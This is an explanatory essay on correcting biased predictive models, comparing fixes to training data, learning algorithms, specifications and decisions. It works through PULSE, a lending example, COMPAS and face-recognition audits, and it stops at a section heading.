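# Where to correct a learned model whose predictions are ethically objectionable: data, algorithm, specification or decision

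## How a learned model comes to make an objectionable prediction, and where it can be changed

A learned model is a rule for making predictions that a computer derives from records of past cases. Lenders use these models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and hospitals use them to estimate who is ill. Because the rule is based on past cases, it can carry forward things that people object to. It may overestimate the risk for members of one group, or estimate it correctly when the risk results from an injustice.

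Anyone who wants to correct an objectionable prediction can intervene at four points. They can change the training data, which consists of recorded cases and their outcomes; the learning algorithm, which fits a model to those cases; the model specification, which sets what the model predicts and from which variables; or the decision that a person or organisation makes after receiving the prediction. People who agree that a prediction is wrong still disagree about which of these to change, partly because they differ on where the fault came from and partly because they do not all mean the same thing by "wrong".

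### The dispute over PULSE

In June 2020 that disagreement became public over a program that sharpens photographs. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to turn a blurry, low-resolution picture of a face into a crisp one. The program cannot recover the lost detail, so it searches the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator from NVIDIA, can produce until it finds one that matches the blurry input when shrunk to the same size. Very many faces would match, so the output is a prediction about the missing detail, and it tends to resemble the faces that the generator produces most readily.

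When a user gave a pixelated photo of Barack Obama to a program that generates sharp faces from blurry ones, it produced the face of a white man. *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (The Verge, 2020) reported that the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and added that the same system, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the way the program searched StyleGAN, the model that generates its faces. He started the search from different random points in the same model and got more varied faces. According to Andrey Kurenkov's chronology in The Gradient (2020), Timnit Gebru, a researcher on fairness in AI, objected that data is not the only source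 of bias, and LeCun answered that he had meant this particular case. *Who's responsible* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2021) contrasts the view that the data is to blame with the view that no dataset will ever be perfectly balanced and that a different learning objective would have done far better.

Menon and colleagues tested several explanations. Neither changing the region that the program searched nor restarting from many random points had any apparent effect, though the second result is hard to reconcile with Klingemann's. The program found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, but these figures don't measure whether the match had the right race. They attributed the problem to StyleGAN, citing a count in which 72.6% of its faces were white. But StyleGAN is the product of both a set of photographs and a training procedure, so this finding does not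 separate the effects of the two.

*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) came closer to separating the effects of data and algorithm, using cats and dogs instead of people. The researchers trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then used PULSE to sharpen images of eight pixels by eight. It turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. With the proportions reversed, 123 of 125 dogs became cats, so LeCun was right that the error follows the data. The researchers then kept the generator trained mostly on dogs but replaced PULSE's search with posterior sampling, which picks an answer at random according to how probable each candidate is given the blurry image. This time 70 cats and 59 dogs came out wrong, so LeCun's critics were also right that the algorithm matters.

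Suppose that 80% of the animals in a population are dogs, and that a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce a given blurry image. The probability that the image shows a dog is then at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, so a program that always gives the most likely answer will say "dog" every time. This failure requires both the unbalanced population and the rule of always giving the most likely answer, and changing either one reduces it. The size of the reduction depends on whether one counts errors or compares error rates. Posterior sampling made similar numbers of errors on cats and dogs, but it got 56% of the cats wrong and 12% of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues concede that the minority's error rate will always be higher.

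### From past cases to a decision

Lending is a better example than faces for following the whole chain, because a wrong prediction can lead to someone being refused a loan. A hypothetical lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, all of whom received a loan. Of these, 600 are in group A and 400 in group B, and the groups differ in some protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or ethics restricts differential treatment). In group A 420 people repaid, and in group B 200 did. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 70% in A and 50% in B. Real lenders do not have such complete records, because they never learn whether the people they turned away would have repaid. This gap is known as the selective labels problem, and Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, count it among the ways that data can mislead.

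The lender wants to know who is creditworthy, but its files don't record that, so it uses whether the borrower repaid within three years as the target variable, or label. It also chooses the variables from which to predict repayment, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, and assumes some relation between them and repayment, for instance that an extra thousand pounds of income has the same effect for everyone. These choices and assumptions make up the specification. The data are the entries themselves, which depend on whose files the lender kept and how accurately its clerks filled them in.

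The learning algorithm then fits the model by adjusting the weight on each variable to make the errors in its predictions for past borrowers as small as possible. A formula called the loss function determines how much each error counts. The fitted model is a fixed rule. When a new applicant from group B enters her income, debts and employment, the model returns a score of 0.58, which the lender reads as a 58% chance of repayment. The lender refuses her because its decision threshold is 0.60. The model did not determine the threshold or the refusal. The lender could have set the threshold at 0.55 or offered her a smaller loan.

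Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, divide a loan system into similar stages and write them as a series of functions: one samples people from a population, others turn what one wants to know about them into recorded columns, another is the fitted model, and a final one turns the model's output into a decision. The notation is useful because repairing one function can leave a fault in another. They illustrate this with two imagined colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses more of them in women, and improves it by adding records of women who had heart attacks. The other builds a model to rate job applicants, finds that it marks women down, and adds many more women to the data, but sees no change. The labels in the hiring data were ratings by human assessors,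 so the added records contained the same prejudice against women.

The terms "algorithm" and "specification" need exact definitions because ordinary usage blurs them. Fazelpour and Danks observe that most talk of "algorithmic bias" concerns the fitted model, not the procedure that produced it. The specification consists of the target variable, the input variables and the relation that the modeller assumes between them. The learning algorithm consists of the loss function, any constraints on the result, the architecture (the form of the mathematical function, such as the number of layers in a neural network) and the training settings. A lender changes the specification if it predicts profit instead of repayment, and changes the algorithm if it still predicts repayment but counts every error in group B double. Either change might be described as a change to "the objective", but the people who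 wanted a different learning objective for PULSE were asking for a change of algorithm.

Architecture is the hardest choice to classify, because a simple architecture can exclude relations that a richer one would pick up. The choice belongs to the specification if it makes a claim about borrowers, such as that income matters equally in both groups. Using twelve layers rather than six makes no such claim and concerns only the fitting. A similar distinction separates specification from data. Correcting a payment that a clerk entered wrongly changes the data, while choosing another column to predict changes the specification, although both alter the labels used in the fitting. Corrections are usually classed as pre-processing (to the data), in-processing (during training) or post-processing (to the outputs), and a change of target does not fit neatly into any of them.

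### Three complaints

The refused applicant may object that the score is inaccurate. Of the people in group B who score 0.58, perhaps 70% in fact repay. The lender may have had too few records from her group, or fitted a single formula to people whose finances work differently. The label may also be flawed, which makes the error hard to catch. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factories where one site is monitored more strictly, so more of its mistakes are recorded. Similarly, if the lender's staff are quicker to write off late payers in group B, its records will include defaults by people who would have repaid given more time. A model that reproduces those records will pass every accuracy test the lender runs, because the tests use the same label.

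Or she may grant that the score is accurate and object to the causes of the difference it reflects. She might argue that people in group B repay less often because employers have underpaid them and earlier lenders refused them loans. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and stress that it arises even when data are perfectly measured and sampled. Fazelpour and Danks describe a university in which racism holds some students back. A model trained on its records will correctly predict that these students are less likely to succeed, and more accurate records would only confirm the prediction, even though the cause lies in the university rather than in the students.

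Her complaint may instead be about how the score is used. The lender built it for three-year loans, but a landlord may now be using it to screen tenants, or the lender may be refusing everyone below the threshold when it could offer them a smaller loan. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, illustrates this with scores that estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Some courts attach stricter penalties to a high score, while the federal probation service uses a similar score to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, so the same error could send a person to prison or to a support programme depending on the setting.

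A single score can draw all these complaints because "bias" has no definite meaning until someone names a standard. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define it as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal, and note that something can deviate from one standard while meeting another. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on what distribution of jobs would be fair and on facts about how people enter those professions, which the percentages don't show.

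A model that gives group B an average score of 50% is unbiased by the statistical standard, since half of the group repaid, but biased by a moral standard on which nobody should be disadvantaged by past exclusion. A lender that raised those scores would introduce a statistical bias to remove a moral one, which Danks and London think is right in some cases. A lender can also remove every statistical bias without resolving the moral objection.

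Moral standards are contested, and a critic may say this makes them a poor basis for correcting models. Fazelpour and Danks argue that models make the problem worse. People with different values can sometimes agree on a policy that serves them all. When they fit a model, however, different values almost always lead to different objective functions and hence to different models, so agreement is harder. Using the statistical standard doesn't avoid this problem, since someone must still choose which outcome to predict and which errors matter most.

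### Measuring the difference between groups

When the complaint is about groups, researchers usually use a few measures. Suppose the lender tries a threshold on its 1,000 past applicants. The lender would approve 315 people in group A, of whom 252 repaid, and 150 in group B, of whom 120 repaid.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. The lender fails it because it approves 52.5% of people in A and 37.5% in B. The true positive rate is the share of those who repaid that the lender would approve, which is 60% in both groups (252 of 420 in A and 120 of 200 in B). The false positive rate is the share of those who defaulted that it would approve, which is 35% in A (63 of 180) and 15% in B (30 of 200). Equalized odds, a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), requires both rates to match across groups,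 so the lender fails this too because its false positive rates differ. Its approvals are equally reliable in both groups, however, since 80% of the approved people repaid in each.

One might naturally want all of these at once. The table compares the lender's first rule with two crude attempts to repair it. In one, the lender also approves 40 people in group B who defaulted. In the other, it randomly refuses 90 of the people in group A whom it would have approved (the figures are averages over the random choice).

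| Rule | Approved, A and B | Approval rate | Approved who repaid | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 315 and 150 | 52.5% and 37.5% | 80% and 80% | 60% and 60% | 35% and 15% |
| Equalized odds | 315 and 190 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 80% and 63% | 60% and 60% | 35% and 35% |
| Demographic parity | 225 and 150 | 37.5% and 37.5% | 80% and 80% | 43% and 60% | 25% and 15% |

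Better repairs exist, among them separate thresholds for each group, but none will satisfy every column. Chouldechova ties the quantities together in one equation, where p is the base rate, PPV the share of approved people who repay, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If PPV is 80% and TPR is 60% in both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate of 35% in A, where p is 0.7, and 15% in B, where p is 0.5. Whenever base rates differ and some approved people default, equal PPVs and equal true positive rates make the false positive rates unequal. Demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery would. In that case, 70% of approved people repay in A and 50% in B.

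Using the scores directly, without a threshold, does not help. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 58% of the people who score 0.58 repay, and likewise for every other score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score can give repayers the same average in both groups, and defaulters the same average in both groups, only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. The lender's figures show why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so if repayers average r and defaulters average d in both groups, then 0.7r + 0.3d = 0.7 in group A and 0.5r + 0.5d = 0.5 in group B. The only solution is r = 1 and d = 0, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. The same limit applies to approximate versions of the conditions, and to human judges as much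 as computers, so a lender cannot avoid it by going back to loan officers.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, so a positive prediction counts against the person. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high-risk as white defendants who did not. The vendor answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims were right. Because recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, equal reliability made some difference in error rates unavoidable. Those recorded rates may themselves be inaccurate. COMPAS predicts rearrest, and Suresh and Guttag point out that police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the record may both misstate who offends and reflect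 an injustice.

Someone has to choose among the measures, and the choice is partly moral. The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), sorts them into three families: independence, which includes demographic parity; separation, which includes equalized odds; and sufficiency, which includes calibration. It ties each family to a different normative idea. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity, first, because a lender could satisfy it by approving reliable people in A and unreliable ones in B, provided the percentages matched. Second, it forbids even perfect prediction, which would approve exactly the 420 and the 200 who repaid, at rates of 70% and 50%. The second objection has force if the recorded outcomes are accurate and just, but someone who believes that injustice produced the gap in repayment would dispute that assumption.

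The measures also become unreliable in small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard audits of such groups often report violations that are only noise. If group B contained 12 young women who repaid, approving one more of them would raise their true positive rate by about eight percentage points.

A larger sample fixes that problem, but we can't identify the cause of a gap from a sample of any size. Equalized odds and demographic parity depend only on the joint statistics of predictions, outcomes and group membership, and Hardt and colleagues proved that different underlying situations can produce identical statistics. The lender's 20-point gap in false positive rates could be the same whether its staff had written off late payers in group B too quickly or employers had underpaid them. Better records would help only in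 the first case.

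## The case for correcting the training data

People who favor correcting the training data argue that a model repeats the mistakes in the records it learns from. If a lender's files make group B look riskier than it is, the lender should correct the files, because otherwise every later correction has to work around the errors.

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) use this to criticise the alternatives. Most fairness constraints, which force some measure to be equal across groups, treat the recorded labels as true, so they equalise the wrong quantity when the labels are wrong for one group. They cite earlier work by Blum and Stangl in which demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all failed to correct for the wrong labels and could make predictions worse for most groups.

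Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, object to giving up accuracy for fairness where a mistake can kill. Some methods equalise error rates by randomising some predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unjustifiable for a score that rates how ill a patient is. They would rather the hospital spent money on better records, which can reduce errors in every group. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, point out that a firm can change its data even when it rents the learning software and has no control over the training.

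### What can be wrong with the records

The lender may have too few records from group B, such as 400 when it needs 4,000, or it may have plenty, but only from the few members of the group whom earlier loan officers trusted. More records will fix either problem if they come from the people the lender missed.

The labels may be wrong, as when staff are too quick to record late payers in group B as defaulters. More records from the same staff would repeat the error. Someone has to find and correct the false defaults, or collect new labels in a different way.

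The features may be badly measured. If many people in group B hold two jobs but the form has room for only one wage, recorded income will predict repayment less well for group B than for group A. A form that records wages from every job would correct this.

Finally, the records may accurately describe unjust conditions, in which case better records won't fix the problem. A lender can still deliberately alter the data to describe a world in which the groups repay at equal rates, but it then has to defend the change as a moral choice.

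The best-known example of people missing from training data comes from face-analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that predict a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two face datasets that researchers used as benchmarks at the time were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned. A shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training data therefore seemed the likely cause, although outsiders could not inspect the vendors' data.

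Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three vendors had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Megvii and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. So vendors could shrink the gap quickly once someone had published it. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from data, because Microsoft said it had both broadened its training data and improved its classifier.

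### Which gaps more data will close

Chen and colleagues offer a way to tell in advance whether more data would help. Suppose the lender drew many sets of 1,000 past applicants from the same population and fitted a model to each. For any one applicant, most of these models would make the same prediction, say "will default". The best possible prediction is the one made by someone who knew the true repayment rate among all people with the same entries in their files.

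Bias, in the narrow sense used here, is the error that arises when the majority verdict differs from the best possible prediction. Variance is the error that arises when single models depart from the majority verdict because they happened to see different records. Noise is the error that even the best prediction makes, since people with identical entries do not all repay. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap in error between two groups splits into the same terms:

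gap = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |

(With yes-or-no predictions the terms carry weights, because an unstable model will sometimes be right where the majority is wrong.)

Each term calls for a different remedy. A difference in bias means that the form of the model suits one group better than the other, for instance because it fits a straight line where group B's finances follow a curve. More data cannot correct this, so the lender needs a more flexible model. A difference in variance usually means that one group has too few records, or more varied ones, and collecting more from that group should reduce it. A difference in noise means that the columns in the file are less informative about one group than about the other. Adding a column, such as a record of rent payments, might help, but adding rows will not. Gathering the new column changes the data,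 and feeding it to the model changes the specification.

The noise term also gives the strongest reason for looking at the data before constraining the model. Suppose the best possible prediction is wrong for 10% of group A and 30% of group B. No model can get group B's error rate below 30% with the present variables, so a constraint that equalises the error rates has to raise group A's. Chen and colleagues accept this only when the model is already close to the best possible and no further variables can be measured.

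They tried the method on three problems. In the first, they used 32,561 American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. Raising the number of training records from 1,000 to 10,000 cut this difference by 40%, but they extrapolated that unlimited records would still leave a difference of about four percentage points. The difference in false positive rates would stay roughly where it was, at about eight points. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest that the available columns explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, and that finer job categories might help.

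For the second problem, Chen and colleagues used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to predict who would die there. The predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up only about 3% of the data, while white patients made up about 71%. A group's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to how accurate its predictions will be. Some differences between ethnic groups shrank as the training set grew. But among cancer patients, where error rates ranged from 12% to 30% depending on the group, they estimated that more patients would not help, and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller histories.

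The third problem was to predict the star rating of a book review from its text. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews concerned books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those against 0.224 for books by men. The estimated noise was almost the same for both, which suggested that the gap came from a shortage of reviews of women's books. With the number of reviews of men's books fixed at 1,939, adding reviews of women's books until the numbers matched was alone enough to bring the error for women's books well below the error for men's.

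These results support targeted collection, but mostly by extrapolation. Chen and colleagues varied the amount of data by using subsets of different sizes from what they already had, and did not gather the laboratory results they recommended. They also chose not to consider wrong labels or historical injustice, so their method would count any falsely recorded default in group B as a real one.

### Reweighing the records already held

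Collecting data takes time, and a lender may want to correct its model with the records it has. One old technique is to count some records more heavily than others during training. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, credits it to Kamiran and Calders (2012), and the city of Amsterdam later tried it on a model that screened welfare applications. Each record gets the weight

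P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The weight for a cell, such as "group A, repaid", is the share of records that would fall into it if group and repayment were independent, divided by the share that actually does. In the lender's files, 60% of applicants belong to A, 62% of all applicants repaid, and 42% both belong to A and repaid, so the weight for this cell is 0.6 × 0.62 / 0.42, or 0.886.

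| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 420 | 0.886 | 372 |
| A, defaulted | 180 | 1.267 | 228 |
| B, repaid | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |
| B, defaulted | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |

Both groups stay the same size, and both now show a 62% repayment rate (372 of 600 and 248 of 400). The lender has not deleted any records or changed any entries.

However, the equality holds only in the weighted training records, and new applicants have no weights. Suppose that the retrained model gives repayers an average score of 0.70 and defaulters 0.49, in both groups. Each group then averages 0.62 over the weighted records. Among real applicants, 70% of A and 50% of B repay, so the average score is 0.637 in A and 0.595 in B. The gap has fallen from 20 points to about 4.

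It is also doubtful that reweighing corrects the records. If some of group B's defaults are false, the lender should find and correct them. Reweighing instead gives every default in group B the same reduced weight, whether true or false. It also reduces the weight of group A's repayers, whose records nobody had disputed. Reweighing makes more sense when the records are accurate but reflect unjust conditions, and the aim is to train the model on data resembling a fairer world.

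### Tracing a gap to particular records

Newer methods try to find the individual records that do the damage. Many of them use influence functions, which estimate how the error on one case would change if a given training record counted slightly more. For a training record j and a test case k, the estimate is

influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error on a case, or how fast that error changes as each of the model's weights changes, and H measures how sharply the total error curves around the fitted weights. A positive result means that record j makes the prediction for case k worse. With this formula, the researcher doesn't have to retrain the model once for every record.

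Jain and colleagues used a related estimate to improve a model's accuracy on the group it predicted least accurately. They computed how much each training record helped or hurt each group, gave most weight to the groups with the highest error, removed the records that did more harm than good, and retrained. In one test, the model predicted whether celebrities in photographs were young or old. The training data had 40,000 pictures of young women and old men but only 10,000 of old women and young men. The ordinary model was right 56.7% of the time in its worst group. Balancing the groups would have meant discarding 30,000 pictures, but they removed about 10,000 and reached 75.6%. A simpler method, which draws equally from every group during training, also reached 75.6%, but it requires a group label for every training picture. Jain and colleagues needed labels only for a small validation set,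 which could matter to an organisation that may not lawfully collect the race of everyone in its files.

Several results from 2025 and 2026 also support correcting the training data. Mulchandani and Kim (*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, 2025) found that models learn misleading associations mainly from a small number of key samples, and removed those samples. Fazla and Hashemi (*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, 2026) found that the usual scores for picking out important samples mostly reflect the misleading feature, so they scored the misleading and relevant features separately. Ordinary training on the samples they selected, sometimes only 10% of the data, beat leading debiasing methods.

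Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, took records of the kind a lender or court would hold and reduced the weight of those that favoured one group at the other's expense, sometimes to zero, while limiting the loss of accuracy. Across seven datasets and four fairness measures, this cut the gap between groups by more than half in 19 of 28 tests. *FairSHAP* (2025) instead alters a small number of entries. This cut the main disparity measure by up to 80% on a German credit dataset and by nearly 40% on the COMPAS data.

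Tracing can also uncover wrong labels. Jørgensen and colleagues took handwritten 4s and 9s, relabelled a fifth of the 9s as 4s, and scored each training image by how much it raised the error on misclassified test images. At one cut-off, they caught almost 90% of the false labels and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the true ones. They then relabelled a fifth of the positive diagnoses in a set of chest X-rays as negative, and the false labels again tended to have higher scores. But they had added errors only to the training data and left the test labels alone. A lender whose staff write off group B too quickly has the same false defaults in its test data, so the method could flag the wrong records.

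Removing a record is also different from correcting it. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines a set of records as responsible for a model's bias if the model becomes less biased when retrained without them. By that definition, an accurate record of a default in group B can be responsible for the gap. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Trusting Fair Data*, warn that removal may discard relevant cases, and ask that the remaining data still cover every group and lose as few records as possible. Removal may also have side effects on other people. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes conditions under which an image model made to forget one group must shift its predictions onto similar groups that it still recognises.

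### Balanced data can hide a disparity

Nearly all of these tests judge a model against recorded labels. Researchers can rarely check what happens when those labels are biased, but *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) does so using an audit study, an experiment in which researchers send out fictitious applications that differ only in the attribute of interest. Economists had sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 job openings in eleven American cities, varying the applicant's age but keeping skills and experience comparable. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones. Since the CVs were otherwise equivalent, the callback rates would have been equal without discrimination.

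Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a firm automating its screening might. They first applied a common correction, randomly deleting older applicants who had no callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. By their counts, this removes about a quarter of the older applicants' records. They then compared false positive rates, counting a predicted callback as a positive.

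To get fairer labels for the comparison, they used a model to predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger applicant and once as an older one. They used the difference between the two predictions to choose which callbacks to move from younger applicants to older ones until the two groups' callback rates matched. The table shows the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones. It covers one of their two types of model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

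| Training data | Test labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | +0.038 |
| Balanced by deletion | As recorded | −0.031 |
| Balanced by deletion | Repaired | +0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +0.017 |

Balancing seemed to have removed and even reversed the advantage of younger applicants when tested on the recorded labels, but the advantage was still there on the repaired labels. It was 0.095 for the other type of model, a neural network, which is the gap of about 10% that Sariola and colleagues report in their summary. Random deletion had evened out the totals without changing the individual decisions, so the training data still contained younger applicants who got a callback because of their age and older ones who missed one because of theirs.

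The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The models predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.58 where guessing scores 0.5. The repaired labels are estimates, and Sariola and colleagues concede that they cannot observe an applicant's true quality and that their repair may introduce new biases. Although they say they want to correct the cases in which age was decisive, their published procedure gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age had the smallest estimated effect. That may be a misprint, but the result depends on which labels they changed.

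Sariola and colleagues take their result as a reason to collect better data. They object to resampling because it changes how many records of each kind the algorithm sees but leaves every biased label in place. A firm with ordinary hiring records cannot tell what the right callback rates would be, because its older and younger applicants may differ in experience. An audit study is designed to rule out such differences. Training on repaired labels also cut the random forest's gap by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017, while lowering accuracy by about one point. This comparison makes the repair look somewhat better than it is, since the same procedure produced the labels for both training and testing.

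Audit studies suit hiring because the label in hiring data is a human decision. The lender could send its own loan officers matched fictitious applications to learn whether the officers treat group B differently, but this wouldn't test its repayment labels, because fictitious borrowers neither repay nor default. To test those labels, the lender would have to apply the same write-off rule to real borrowers in both groups, lend to some applicants it would normally refuse, and wait three years.

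## The case for changing the learning algorithm

A lender that cannot wait three years for better records can change how its model learns from the records it has. Two models trained on the same records can treat group B very differently, so the size of the disparity depends on more than the records. The lender also controls its training procedure completely, but it may never find every fault in its records.

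Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its data. She argues that correcting the data works only if someone knows in advance which features cause the harm and has complete labels for the protected attributes and all their proxies. Both are usually infeasible for images, video and text. Datasets encode racial categories inconsistently, people often find questions about race intrusive, and a model can reconstruct a missing attribute from proxies. If some faults will always remain in the data, the harm they cause depends partly on the model's design.

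Hooker objects that calling bias a data problem lets the people who design and train models leave it to somebody else. She doesn't want anyone to neglect the data either.

### Why rare cases suffer most

Most learning algorithms minimise the average loss over all training records. If an adjustment to the lender's model would correct 30 predictions in group A but cause 24 new errors in group B, training will make the adjustment because total errors fall by six. Group B's error rate nevertheless rises by six percentage points. A model flexible enough to fit both groups would avoid the conflict, but every model's flexibility is limited. Hooker compares training to building a house from a fixed supply of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms.

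Several common design choices tighten those limits. For example, engineers compress neural networks to run on phones, often by pruning them (deleting most of their weights). A network with fewer weights can fit fewer patterns, and keeping the common ones gives the lowest average loss.

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from the finished model. It usually works by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. The cap reduces the influence of unusual records most, because the model fits them badly at first and they would otherwise change its weights the most. The noise then obscures patterns that only a few records share. Hooker cites an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which these techniques reduced accuracy most on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in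 *Where to Intervene?*, describe the increased disparity between groups as a consistent finding.

Even the length of training matters, because networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones. Stopping early leaves more of the rare cases unlearned.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) measured how compression affected a network trained to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Before compression, the network missed 19% of the blond women and 63% of the blond men. Deleting 95% of its weights lowered its overall accuracy only slightly, from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the false positive rate (the share of people without blond hair whom the network labelled blond) rose by 50% among men and by 6% among women.

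Those percentages make a small change look large. Among men the rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.39%, and among women from 4.12% to about 4.38%. The network also missed a larger share of blond people after pruning, and that share rose more among women (from 19% to 27%) than among men (from 63% to 68%). Pruning harmed the groups unevenly, but the rarer group did not fare worse on every measure.

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) later found that networks could lose up to 90% of their weights without showing added bias, given a different pruning method and some further training. This is a reason not to condemn all compression, and it also supports Hooker's broader point, because the outcome depended on how the researchers trained and pruned the networks.

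### Searching for a fairer architecture

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, tested many more design choices in face recognition, in which a program matches a photograph to another picture of the same person. They trained 29 architectures in 355 runs, varying the loss function, the learning rate and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). They used two sets of celebrity photographs, balanced between men and women, so a shortage of women's pictures cannot explain the disparities they found.

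Each photograph's score was the number of pictures of other people that the model placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. Disparity was the difference between the average scores for men and for women, and it varied widely between designs.

A program then searched 729 variants of one good architecture, the Dual Path Network, together with its training settings. On the larger dataset, the best variant had an error rate of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the original network. This is a modest gain, but three standard corrections each raised both the error and the disparity of the original network. One mislabels some training pictures of the group that the model recognises better, another changes the loss, and the third removes sensitive information from the trained network's output.

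On the smaller dataset, the mislabelling method cut the disparity of one of the new networks from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised its error rate from 3.25% to 5.20%. The same method raised the disparity of another new network from 1.96 to 4.50 and almost quadrupled its error rate. Testing a correction to the data on a single architecture could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about that correction.

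Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in architectures. Their experiment does not establish this, because loss functions and training settings varied too. They also warn that results from a few datasets may not hold elsewhere, although their networks kept their advantage on other datasets in comparisons of groups by race and by age.

### Equally accurate models and the cost of correction

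In the same runs, accuracy was only weakly related to disparity. Among models with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between the two was 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other. A developer who picks the most accurate model therefore does little to control its disparity.

The lender may be in the same position. Its first rule, with approval rates 15 points apart, makes 341 errors on the 1,000 past applicants, approving 93 who defaulted and refusing 248 who repaid. Another model could make the same number of errors while approving 47.5% of each group. It would have to approve 230 repayers and 55 defaulters in A, and 147 repayers and 43 defaulters in B. The lender can find out whether its files support such a model only by training more models.

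A lender can make its model fairer without making it less accurate as long as another model has the same accuracy and a smaller disparity. The correction takes computing time but adds no errors. Once no such model exists, any further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) presents a way to estimate this limit, using estimated probabilities of each outcome instead of yes-or-no labels. A lender could use such an estimate to check a claim that it cannot reduce disparity further without losing accuracy.

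Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, take as a guiding principle that one should prefer the least discriminatory of equally effective models. But if the lender trains 300 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap may be partly due to luck. Dooley and colleagues retrained their best models from three random starting points, and the results for some architectures varied a great deal. Two models with the same number of errors may also refuse different people, so the choice between them still matters to individual applicants.

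### Training under a constraint

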